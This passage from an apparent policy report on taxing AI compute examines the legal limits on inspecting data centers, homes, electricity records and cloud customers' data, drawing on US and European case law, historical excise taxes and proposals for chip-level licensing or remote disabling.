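Some businesses have less protection from searches. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search of a licensed gun dealer's locked storeroom. The dealer had chosen a heavily regulated trade and accepted a federal license, so he knew that inspectors would come.

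The U.S. Supreme Court stated the rule most fully in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five police officers visited a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, and the owner admitted he had neither the license nor the record book that state law required. The officers copied the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts and checked them on a police computer, much as a tax inspector would check chips against a registry. They found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen.

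The Court upheld the search. It held that inspectors may enter a "closely regulated" business without a warrant if three conditions are met:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The statute does the job of a warrant by telling owners to expect inspections and limiting their time, place and scope.

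In 2015 the Court narrowed the exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand and made refusal a crime. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Court struck the rule down, five to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral party review the demand before they faced punishment. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as applying to most government inspection programs.

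The city had argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels need licenses and have to follow many rules, but the majority wrote that they do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (Los Angeles Times, *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015).

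### Applying the tests to a data center

Under these tests, a data center looks more like a hotel than a gun shop. Owing a tax and keeping records for auditors wouldn't make it closely regulated, since nearly every business does both, and in *Barlow's* the Court refused to classify all American businesses that way.

Congress could try to create a closely regulated industry by requiring every data center to hold a license, keep a log of its chips and accept regular inspections. The industry could qualify even though it is new. In *Burger*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier statement that a new industry such as nuclear power could qualify. But after *Patel*, Congress would probably have to show that data centers endanger the public, which would be easier under a law about dangerous AI than under one meant to raise money.

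If data centers did count as closely regulated, a tax would easily meet the first condition, because *Burger* lists protecting government revenue from fraud among the substantial interests the Court had already accepted. The second condition would be harder to meet. In *Burger*, the Court thought surprise crucial because stolen parts can pass through a junkyard quickly, but moving 10,000 chips out of a data center takes weeks and leaves evidence such as truck traffic and lost customers. An owner could remove a few servers in an evening, however, so whether a tax meets the second condition may depend on the size of the site.

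The current power of entry might well fail the third condition. It limits inspections to the daytime and to taxable objects, but it doesn't limit how often officials may come or set rules for how they choose whom to visit. Congress could fix this by, for instance, allowing inspectors to visit each site above 1 megawatt at most once a year, and smaller business sites only when a random draw selects them.

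States could face stricter rules under their own constitutions. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court declined to follow *New York v. Burger* and rejected the exception for closely regulated businesses. A New York tax on chips would therefore need a warrant procedure even if a federal tax did not.

Needing a warrant to inspect large sites would be a small burden on a tax authority. An application might take an official a day or two, which is little work when the example site owes $6.2 million in its first year at Loudoun's rate. Most owners would let the inspector in anyway, since a refusal invites a closer audit. If the authority mainly wants invoices and ledgers, it can issue a summons for them. An owner can challenge an IRS summons in court before handing anything over, which is the kind of review *Patel* requires.

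### Eight GPUs at home

At Loudoun's rate, someone who keeps eight H100s in a spare bedroom, at $30,000 each, would owe about $5,000 in tax in the first year and $15,000 over five years. For eight gaming GPUs at $2,000 each, the tax would be about $330 in the first year and $1,000 over five years.

As written, the federal entry power would cover a bedroom, but the Constitution would still protect it. A home is not a closely regulated business, and *Burger* says people can expect less privacy in business premises than in a home. After *Camara*, the government probably couldn't even collect the $500 penalty from a resident who refused to admit an inspector who had no warrant.

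The inspector could ask for a warrant of the kind the Court allowed in *Camara*, which lets a city inspect a whole area of housing without suspecting any particular resident, based on facts such as the age of the buildings. Those inspections can find hazards such as faulty wiring, which can't be seen from the street and can burn down the neighbors' homes. GPUs are also hard to see from the street, but an unpaid tax of $330 endangers nobody, so a judge would have much less reason to allow a routine search of homes. No court has ruled on such a tax.

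The other route is an ordinary search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An invoice showing that a dealer delivered eight H100s to the house, together with a signed statement that nobody there owns any, might be enough. The invoice alone would not prove a crime, since the buyer could have resold the chips or misunderstood the law. With such an invoice, the authority could instead send a tax bill without entering the house and leave the resident to dispute it.

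Many small AI businesses would operate from homes. In *G. M. Leasing*, the agents weren't sure whether the cottage was an office or a residence, and the U.S. Supreme Court treated their uncertainty as another reason to involve a judge. An inspector who finds that a company's registered address is above a garage would be wise to assume it is a home.

### Heat and electricity records

In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps in his Oregon home. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much hotter than neighboring homes. A judge issued a search warrant based on the image, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

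In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that using the thermal imager was a search. The government needs a warrant to use a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The dissenters argued that the heat had already left the house, and that neighbors can notice escaping heat themselves when snow melts on a roof.

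Eight H100s in a server give off up to 10 kilowatts of heat, so they could show up on a thermal camera much as Kyllo's lamps did. A tax authority therefore can't fly heat-sensing drones over American suburbs to look for such servers, as Malaysian police do to find Bitcoin miners. It is less clear how long the rule will hold in its present form, because the Court left open what happens once a device is in general use, and anyone can now buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone.

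Data centers have less legal protection than homes against observation from outside. In 1986 the Supreme Court allowed environmental regulators to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant, and in *Kyllo* it treated that case as different because the plant was not a home. Photographing a data center's cooling towers from the air should be lawful for the same reason.

Kyllo's electricity bills did not raise the same problem. Federal courts have generally held that customers can't expect privacy in ordinary billing records, because the utility already has them. The average American home uses about 900 kilowatt-hours a month, and a fully loaded H100 server would add about 7,300. A home running one would therefore stand out from its monthly bill, but the bill wouldn't identify what was using the electricity.

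Smart meters record electricity use often enough that the readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they run. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city-owned utility in Illinois conducted a search by recording each home's use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city used the data to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or let officials outside the utility see them easily.

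A tax authority would be one of those outside officials. It would have a stronger legal case for requesting businesses' annual electricity use than for requesting 15-minute readings from every house. State privacy laws may restrict it further. In November 2025, a California court ended a program in which Sacramento's public utility had given police lists of homes with high electricity use, which officers used to look for marijuana. The court found that regularly searching the records of whole zip codes did not count as an investigation under the state's privacy law for utility customers.

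### Tax inspections in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's home and correspondence, and the European Court of Human Rights has long interpreted "home" to include business premises. A government may interfere with this right in order to collect taxes, but only under a law that restrains its officials.

Italy's law did not, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025). The case combined thirteen applications, nearly all from companies in and around Foggia, in the south. Tax officials or revenue police had visited the applicants' premises between 2018 and 2022. They copied the data on one company's server and visited another company on eighteen different dates.

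The companies let the officials in, but they had little choice. A business that withheld documents risked a fine of €1,000 to €8,000 and could not use those documents later in its own defense. The authority could also estimate what the business owed. The court therefore treated the visits as an interference with the companies' rights, though a less serious one than a criminal search.

It found three faults. Officials didn't have to give any reason for choosing a business, and several authorizations mentioned only an "autonomous initiative" of the revenue police. Once inside, they could ask for almost any document, whether or not it concerned the years under audit. And the companies had no effective way to challenge a visit. The tax courts would hear a challenge only if a tax bill followed, perhaps years later, and the government couldn't point to a single business that had won such a case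 in the civil courts. A taxpayers' ombudsman could make recommendations, but the tax authority was free to ignore them.

The court did not demand a judge's permission before each visit. It accepted that tax authorities need fairly wide powers at the start of an audit, and that other safeguards can make up for the lack of a warrant. It told Italy to do the following:

- State in law or binding guidance when officials may enter business premises.
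- Have officials justify each visit by those criteria.
- Prevent indiscriminate access to documents, or at least stop officials from keeping and using unrelated ones.
- Tell the business, by the start of the audit at the latest, the reasons for it, its scope, the right to professional help and the consequences of refusing.
- Provide a binding review before the audit ends, whether or not a tax bill follows.

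Each applicant received €3,200. Italy changed its law in 2025 to require officials to give reasons for a visit. But Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the change falls short of what the judgment requires.

A European chip tax could meet these conditions without much trouble. If the registry's random draw selects the sites to inspect and the authority keeps a record of the draw, a court can check why a site was chosen. The court was skeptical of selection criteria that outsiders cannot verify, and noted that Italy published nothing about which premises its officials visited over time. Limiting the scope of an inspection would also be simple, because an inspector who wants serial numbers does not need to copy a company's server.

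Italian law was already stricter for private homes. A public prosecutor, who in Italy belongs to the judiciary, must authorize entry and can do so only where there are serious signs of a tax violation. For premises that are both home and business, the prosecutor had to authorize the visit but did not have to give reasons. The Strasbourg court found that inadequate too in a later case, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The owner of eight GPUs in a home office would therefore have stronger protection than Italian law originally gave.

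### Chimneys and cider

The English hearth tax of 1662 charged 2 shillings a year on each hearth. At first householders reported their own hearths to the local constable. Because the tax raised much less than hoped, Parliament amended the law in 1663 and 1664 to have officials count the hearths themselves. The new collectors, known as chimney men, could enter a house in the daytime with a constable.

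The chimney men were widely hated, but the tax lasted 27 years and eventually brought in about £200,000 a year. Parliament abolished it in 1689, soon after William and Mary took the throne. In the act, Parliament called the tax "a badge of slavery upon the whole people" because it exposed every man's house "to be entered into, and searched at pleasure" by strangers.

The inspections were not the only reason given for the repeal. The sentence those words come from first calls the tax a great oppression to the poor. The new king had also just replaced an unpopular one, so he had good reason to give up a hated tax. The repeal suggests that counting hearths indoors made the tax unpopular, but not that it made the tax impossible to collect. The window tax, which was less intrusive, lasted 155 years.

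The cider tax of 1763 failed faster. Lord Bute's government charged cider makers 4 shillings a hogshead, and many of them were farmers making cider for their own households. The tax gave excise officers the right to enter private homes. Families who drank their own cider could instead pay a fixed yearly sum per person, but crowds in the cider counties of western England still protested. Bute resigned within weeks, and in 1766 Parliament replaced the tax with duties on traded cider.

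The protesters also objected that the tax fell on only a few counties, and Bute was already unpopular for other reasons. Still, the intrusion into homes seems to have mattered, because Parliament kept taxing cider but moved the tax from the farmhouse to the dealer. A government could similarly tax AI used at home by charging the seller of the GPU, without visiting the buyer.

Excise officers had meanwhile been visiting businesses for a century. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Colonnade*, an English law of 1660 let them enter brewhouses on demand at any time, and Massachusetts passed a similar law in 1692. By the 1780s Britain had nearly 5,000 excise officers, who constantly visited brewers, maltsters and soap makers, and the excise was the government's largest source of revenue. In 1791, the year the Fourth Amendment took effect, Congress let inspectors enter registered distilleries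 and storehouses in the daytime, measure the spirits and take samples if they paid the usual price.

Businesses sometimes protested against such inspections. In 1733 Prime Minister Robert Walpole dropped a plan to extend the excise to wine and tobacco after merchants and crowds protested, partly over the officers' powers. American colonists also resented inspections of business premises, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited that history in *Barlow's* when it refused to limit the Fourth Amendment to homes. But brewers put up with regular inspection for generations. They were fairly few, they could add the tax to their prices, and they probably benefited when an officer caught a rival who was underselling them by evading it. All three points would apply to large data centers.

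### Television licenses

Britain still enforces a charge that depends on what people do at home. A household needs a license, which cost £174.50 in 2025, to watch live television on any channel or to use the BBC's streaming service. A contractor working for the BBC compares a list of addresses with a list of licenses and writes to homes that have none. It then sends officers to some of the homes that haven't convinced it they don't need a license.

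The officers can enter only if the resident agrees or a court has issued a warrant. To get a warrant, they must give a magistrate reasonable grounds for believing that someone is committing an offense and that there is evidence of it in the home. They rarely apply for one. In the mid-2010s, courts granted at most a few hundred warrants a year, while prosecutors brought well over 100,000 cases, mostly based on what residents had told officers at the door. The maximum fine is £1,000.

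Prosecutions have since fallen to a few tens of thousands a year. The BBC put evasion at 12.5% for the year to March 2025, roughly twice the rate of a decade earlier. A parliamentary committee found in November 2025 that visits to unlicensed homes had risen by half in a year without producing more licence sales or successful prosecutions. Officers struggle to get anyone to answer the door, and people who watch on a laptop don't need an aerial that might reveal they are watching.

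About three-quarters of the people convicted through doorstep enforcement are women. Reviews have attributed this partly to women being more likely to be at home and to speak to the officer. A tax on home GPUs that relied on visits could likewise fall mostly on the people who answer the door, regardless of who in the household owns the computer.

About seven in eight households that need a TV license buy one, even though inspectors almost never enter a home by force. Most homes have a television, so it makes sense for the BBC to write to addresses without a license. A chip tax would lack this advantage. Very few homes contain an H100, so an authority that wrote to every address without a registered chip would be writing to nearly everyone.

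## Access to customers' data and controls built into chips

A tax authority can sometimes find out how chips are used without visiting a data center. It can ask the cloud company that rents them out, or require chips that transmit data about their use. It can also require chips that stop working if the tax is unpaid. The law limits what the authority can make a cloud company reveal about its customers. Objections to built-in controls are mostly about security and ownership.

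### Totals, names and content

Suppose a hospital rents 100 H100s for 30 days to train a model that reads X-rays. The least sensitive facts about this rental are the total usage, 72,000 chip-hours, and the total payment, $144,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The hospital's name, address and bank details are more sensitive because they identify the customer. The content of the work (the X-rays, the software and the finished model) is the most sensitive.

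To send a bill, the cloud provider needs the usage totals and the customer's identity, but it doesn't need the content of the customer's data and often can't read it. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their data hidden from the provider. All three offer encryption for stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys themselves. Microsoft also promises not to build back doors into its products or give any government its encryption keys.

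Encrypting stored files doesn't protect data while a chip is calculating with it, because the chip normally has to decrypt it first. Confidential computing protects the data during this step. The chip signs a statement that it is genuine and that its protections are switched on. The customer's software checks the signature and sends the chip a key. The chip then decrypts the data inside a protected area that the provider's staff can't read, and encrypts the results before they leave.

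The provider can still see which customer rented the chips, for how long, and how much encrypted data went in and out, but it can't count the tokens a model produced. If an AI company uses confidential computing, its cloud provider therefore can't do the log comparison that is the first step in Irwin and colleagues' audit of a token tax.

### The 2024 rule on cloud customers

The US government has already proposed making cloud companies report on some of their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was a draft rule aimed at foreign hackers. It would have required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and to tell the Commerce Department when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu, each report would have included the customer's name, address, source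 of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

The rule applied when a provider had "knowledge" of such a training run. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included being aware that such a run was highly probable, so a provider couldn't avoid the rule by choosing not to find out.

CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group, objected that the proposal ignored the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to have a subpoena, court order or warrant to get customers' records. It also warned that a store of identity data would attract attackers.

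Under the Stored Communications Act, an agency can obtain a customer's name, address, payment details and session times with a subpoena, but it needs a court order for most other records, and providers generally insist on a warrant for content. The act also limits when providers can volunteer customer records to the government. Congress could write an exception into the tax law if it wanted a yearly list of everyone who rented AI chips. A state legislature can't amend a federal statute, so a state that asked for the same list would probably face a legal challenge.

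The 2024 rule never took effect. It rested on two executive orders. One, which President Trump signed at the end of his first term, dealt with verifying customers' identities. The other was President Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed.

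### When a provider acts for the government

Lu argues that forcing providers to open their customers' data could violate the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restrains only the government, so anyone making this argument must first show that a private company has become the government's agent.

Courts have addressed this question mainly in cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the images they find but doesn't require them to look for them. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that Google was not a government agent when it compared users' files with known images, because no law compelled the comparison. Another court accepted Facebook's brief statement that it had its own business reasons for monitoring.

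By the same logic, Lu thinks the 2024 rule would not have turned providers into government agents, since it would have required them only to report what they knew, not to search. The rule's broad definition of knowledge makes this a little less certain, because a cautious provider might have started searching to avoid an accusation of willful blindness.

A tax law that ordered cloud companies to open customers' files and count tokens would be much easier to challenge. The companies would have no business reason to do this, and they design their products to prevent it. By contrast, an AI company that sells access to its own model already counts tokens to bill its customers, so it can report the total without searching anything new.

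Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open a file found in a company's voluntary search if only the company's software, and no employee, flagged it. An inspector might therefore need a warrant to look at a customer's work that a provider's software had flagged as untaxed AI use.

### When a customer can expect privacy

Lu next argues that customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their data. Someone who encrypts a file clearly expects it to stay private. It is harder to show that society should accept that expectation as reasonable. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which courts have long treated as a sign that the contents are private, and cites a lower court that made a similar comparison for encrypted files.

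Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, rejected this idea in 2001. According to Lu, Kerr argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment has never protected either. Others replied that an investigator can translate French or guess a code word but can't guess a modern encryption key, so encryption works more like a lock. Lu adds that Kerr wrote before the Supreme Court began to treat digital records differently from physical ones.

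The disagreement matters less for cloud customers than it seems to. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, compares files stored with an internet company to belongings in a rented locker, and would give both the same protection. On that view, the hospital's X-rays are protected even if the hospital didn't encrypt them. Because Kerr's test depends on control, it would protect the X-rays, which the hospital chose to store, but probably not the log of chip-hours, which the provider generated.

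The law is less clear when the customer has agreed to be monitored. In 2020 a federal court in California held that a man who accepted Microsoft's terms of service had consented to the company scanning his files. But in 2010 an appeals court had ruled that an email provider's right to look at messages did not remove its customers' privacy. Kerr thinks a private contract can't create or extinguish Fourth Amendment rights. If he is right, a government couldn't get around the amendment by having every provider add a clause about tax audits.

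### Records held by someone else

The main obstacle to these privacy claims is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. It comes partly from a 1976 tax case, in which the Supreme Court allowed investigators to use the bank records of Mitch Miller, whom they suspected of making whiskey without paying the tax on it. The Court reasoned that Miller had given the information to the bank and had taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. Three years later the Court applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials.

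Lu concludes that chip-hours, payments and usage logs are probably also unprotected, because providers use them for routine business. Encrypted content should remain protected, since the customer never really shared it.

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users, and the police narrowed the list and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that taking this data wasn't a search, because Chatrie had chosen to let Google record his location.

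Six of the nine justices disagreed, and five of them joined the majority opinion. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of location history is a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records are far more revealing than bank slips or dialed numbers, and because people don't share them in the ordinary sense merely by using a phone. The majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when they are stored on Google's servers. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

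The ruling strengthens Lu's argument about content, which was made before the decision. Few lawyers would now want to argue that a hospital gives up its privacy in X-rays by storing them in the cloud. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, calls the ruling part of the doctrine's "slow death", and the National Law Review describes it as important for any business that holds customer data.

But the Court did not overrule the decisions on bank and telephone records, and a cloud bill resembles a bank record. A monthly total of 72,000 chip-hours reveals little about anyone's private life. Detailed logs are riskier for the authority to demand, because a minute-by-minute record of when one person used a chatbot might reveal much more.

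The nearest tax precedent is the IRS's search for undeclared cryptocurrency. In 2017 a court ordered the exchange Coinbase to hand over records on about 14,000 customers. A customer sued, and an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the third-party doctrine applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, a year before it decided *Chatrie*. After that decision, another court could read the doctrine more narrowly. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on a tax summons for cloud records.

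*Chatrie* also shows how a company can avoid such disputes by no longer holding the data. In July 2025 Google moved location history from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer this kind of warrant. A cloud provider could similarly stop keeping detailed usage logs, so a tax that depends on those logs would have to require providers to keep them.

Kerr's brief supporting the government also argues that when a computer scans a database for matches, it doesn't search the records that fail to match, because nobody learns anything about them. A tax authority might use much the same argument to defend a program that counted tokens inside the protected area and released only the total. But the majority didn't adopt Kerr's argument, and it stressed that even an inspection that reveals very little is a search.

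### Ordering a company to write a back door

The rest of Lu's argument concerns the providers' own rights. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak, including laws that force companies to disclose information. Courts are lenient when a commercial disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome, so a provider would have little basis to object to reporting its chip-hours. It would have a better case against the part of the 2024 rule that depended on whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because judging that requires an opinion. A tax that made providers classify their customers' work as AI or not could raise the same problem, particularly if they can't see the work.

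Lu thinks an order to build decryption tools would be worse. In the best-known dispute of this kind, in 2016, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted Apple to write software to bypass the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that the order compelled it to speak, but the FBI found another way into the phone and the court never settled the question.

Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. Cloud companies publicly promise privacy and use encryption software to keep that promise. By this reasoning, requiring a back door would force them to express a view about privacy that they reject, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow order. An order that exposed every customer to find a few would be too broad, and the people it was aimed at could still encrypt their own data.

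This is the weakest part of Lu's argument. As Lu acknowledges, many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and several commentators consider ordinary encryption software functional. The older cases protected academics who wanted to publish encryption code, and did not involve a company that refused to write any. If advertising a feature were enough to turn it into speech, manufacturers could challenge many product rules on the same ground.

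A tax authority may never need to test this point, because it only wants an amount of money and can charge a standard rate if it can't read the content. The FBI had no such alternative, since it wanted the contents of one particular phone.

### Which taxes need which information

The table shows what an authority would need to know about cloud customers under each kind of tax.

| Tax | Totals | Customers' identities | Content |
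|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, or electricity used | No | Only to find who owns servers in a shared building | No |
| Data center revenue, or chip-hours sold | Yes | A sample, for audits | No |
| AI services sold to households | Yes | Yes, to separate households from businesses | No |
| FLOP performed | Yes, with data on how hard the chips worked | A sample, for audits | Not if the authority trusts the chips' counters |
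| Tokens sold | Yes | A sample, for audits | Sometimes, to check the count or the model |
| AI use only, or with an exemption for AI development | Yes | Usually | Often |

Under present law, an authority has a strong legal basis for requesting totals. It can probably get customers' identities as well, if Congress authorizes the request and providers have a chance to contest it. To get customers' content, it would probably need a warrant or something close to it, and no court has decided whether a government can order a cloud company to undo confidential computing. This is a practical reason to tax chips, electricity or revenue, and to avoid exemptions that depend on what a customer was doing.

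### What a built-in control would do

A control built into the chip could supply some of this information without involving the cloud company. The mildest kind would make the chip permanently report its location or how much work it has done. O'Gara and colleagues also describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid license.

For a tax, an offline license would work like a prepaid electricity meter. The owner pays the authority and receives a small file containing the chip's ID and the number of operations the owner has paid for. The authority signs the file with its private key. The chip checks the signature, counts its own operations and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. At 3 cents per 10^18 FLOP, an H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would use up a $100 license in about three months.

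Remote disabling is the most drastic control. The authority, or the chip maker on its behalf, sends a signal that shuts the chip down. An owner could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet, but that wouldn't keep the chip running if it depended on a license that expires.

### The case for built-in controls

A prepaid license would collect the tax without tax returns, audits or site visits. It would work even for self-hosting. A chip in a law firm's server room or someone's basement would stop working without a license, so its owner could not avoid the tax by hiding it.

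The chip's report could also reveal very little, because the authority needs only one signed number per chip, and that number contains no information about the hospital's X-rays. Lu supports such mechanisms for that reason. If the chip can prove how much work it did, nobody has to make the cloud provider decrypt anything.

O'Gara and colleagues expect the side effects outside AI to be small, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023 were AI chips for data centers. They also see commercial advantages, because governments that can check where chips are might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and chip makers could enforce their own terms, such as Nvidia's restrictions on using gaming GPUs in data centers.

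### Security weaknesses

In an essay, the security researcher Rohlf (2024) compares built-in controls to the copy protection on films and games, which people have been breaking for decades. Building the control into the silicon makes it harder to defeat but takes up space that could hold more computing circuits. A software control is cheaper, but the protected areas of ordinary processors have often had security flaws. Rohlf concludes that a control would have to be "near perfect" to be useful for long.

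A tax could work with weaker protection, as long as defeating the control on each chip is expensive. An H100 at 40% of its maximum speed would owe about $1,900 over five years at the rate above, so few owners would spend $5,000 per chip to get around the control. The danger is the other kind of flaw Rohlf describes, a mistake in software that every chip shares. Once someone published a way to exploit it, owners could evade the tax at almost no cost.

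Building an off switch into chips also creates risks worse than a lost year of tax. If criminals or a hostile government stole the key that signs licenses or sent false shutdown signals, they might be able to stop the chips in hospitals, banks and power companies. An ordinary breakdown could also stop chips. If licenses lasted 90 days and the office that renews them was offline for a week, about 8% of the chips would stop. A grace period would solve that problem but would not prevent an attack. A chip that only reports avoids both problems because it has no off switch.

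### Later uses

A government that installed the controls to collect a tax might later use them for other purposes, such as refusing licenses to a company it disliked or demanding more detailed reports. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that badly designed mechanisms could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity, and call for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it.

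A statute can limit what chips report, but a later legislature can repeal it. Limits in the hardware last longer, since a chip that can produce only a single total can't be made to report anything more. But such limits conflict with security, because engineers need to be able to update the software when they find a flaw, and whoever can update it can also add functions. Rohlf notes that patching is already difficult when the machine's owner doesn't want the patch.

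### Nvidia, China and foreign buyers

Foreign customers may refuse to buy a chip that another government can monitor or switch off. China has publicly objected to such features. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Chinese officials then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20.

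Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a company blog post that August, published in English and Chinese, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they should never have back doors or kill switches. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in access for the government. A researcher found a way around the access feature in 1994, and the project failed.

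Reber did not reject all monitoring, and distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the user can turn off, such as a service for finding a lost phone. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is software of the optional kind, because customers choose to install it and it can't shut a chip down. But a tax authority couldn't rely on a meter that owners may switch off, and Nvidia's public position is hard to reconcile with a compulsory one.

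Both sides had other interests, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode still suggests that suspicion alone can hurt sales, because nobody had shown that the H20 contained a back door. O'Gara and colleagues reply that the alternative may be an export ban, which loses the foreign customer altogether. That argument supports a location check that makes a sale possible, but not an American tax meter, which would give a buyer in Malaysia no benefit. Congress could require the meter only in chips sold in the United States, but owners could then bring in unmetered chips from abroad.

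### Who controls the machine

Someone who pays $30,000 for a chip expects to decide when it runs. Remote controls on other kinds of property have been misused. By 2014 American lenders had fitted about two million cars with devices that could stop the engine from starting if the borrower missed a payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, later found that some lenders had used these devices on borrowers who weren't behind on their payments.

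Supporters can point out that the same technology also protects owners. In 2022, after Russian troops took farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, someone locked the machines remotely so the thieves couldn't use them. A tax authority, however, would use such a lock against the rightful owner rather than a thief.

Before the IRS seizes property for unpaid tax, the law normally requires it to give 30 days' notice and offer a hearing. A court might well treat switching off a company's chips as equivalent to seizing them, and require the same steps. Letting a license expire is harder to classify, because the authority takes nothing and only declines to renew the license.

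Switching off the chips is also a poor way to collect a debt. The 10,000-chip example site earns about $384,000 a day, so a ten-day shutdown would cost it as much revenue as a whole year of the FLOP tax. An owner that disputed the bill would probably have to pay first and argue later. Chips that a third party can disable are also worth less to lenders as collateral. An authority that can already fine the owner or take money from its bank account gains little from an off switch, unless the tax is meant to slow AI development rather than raise money.

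These controls would not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips already in use unless the makers could add the controls through software updates and owners accepted the updates. Rohlf points out that people who want to avoid a control will use hardware without one. A licensing requirement would therefore make old chips more valuable and give owners a reason to keep them running.

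## Compliance costs and how small an owner the tax should reach

Collecting a tax costs money, and some of that cost is the same for an owner with eight chips as for one with 800. Taxing owners below a certain size does more harm than good. That threshold affects how much monitoring a hardware tax needs, because small owners are the hardest to find.

### What owners pay

A return based on purchase records adds little work for a company that already lists its equipment for income tax. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxing AI, since firms of every size already know how to file a tax return, whereas other AI rules may force a small firm to hire specialists. The advantage mostly disappears if the tax depends on new measurements. If a sensor cost $200 per chip, for example, the 10,000-chip example site would spend $2 million, more than half of the $3.8 million it would owe in a year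 under the FLOP tax described earlier.

Delays cost money too. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, its new owner loses $336 when it sits idle for a week until a registry confirms the change of ownership. If an inspection interrupts a training run that uses all 10,000 of a site's chips, the site loses $20,000 an hour, even if the inspector wants to see only 59 of them.

Owners also have to reveal business secrets. A list of chips by address shows how much capacity a company has and where it is expanding, and usage records show how efficiently it works. If a competitor gets this information, the owner can't undo the damage.

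Official estimates of compliance costs are rough. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 draft rule on cloud customers would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million, too wide a range to be much use for planning. The Congressional Budget Office's upper estimate for the proposed checks on exported chips is about $200 million. If the checks covered two million chips a year, that would be $100 per chip, which is small compared with a price of $30,000.

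### What the authority pays

The authority's largest cost is probably staff. Suppose an auditor costs $150,000 a year, including office space and benefits, and can handle 75 small owners in that time. Each owner then costs the authority $2,000.

County assessors can check invoices, but enforcing a tax on operations requires people who can tell whether a chip's counter is accurate. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with companies to hire them. For 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. At $250,000 per engineer, the full amount would pay for 40.

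The authority also has to protect what it collects. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, stole the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people and gave them to journalists. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in January 2024. A registry of AI chips would be useful to thieves as well as journalists, because the chips are portable and worth $30,000 each, and the registry would list their addresses.

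### The survey that Bitcoin miners stopped

In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, told 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use. It used an emergency procedure to begin without the usual public comment period. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental group, supported the survey because grid operators lacked the data to plan for the miners' demand.

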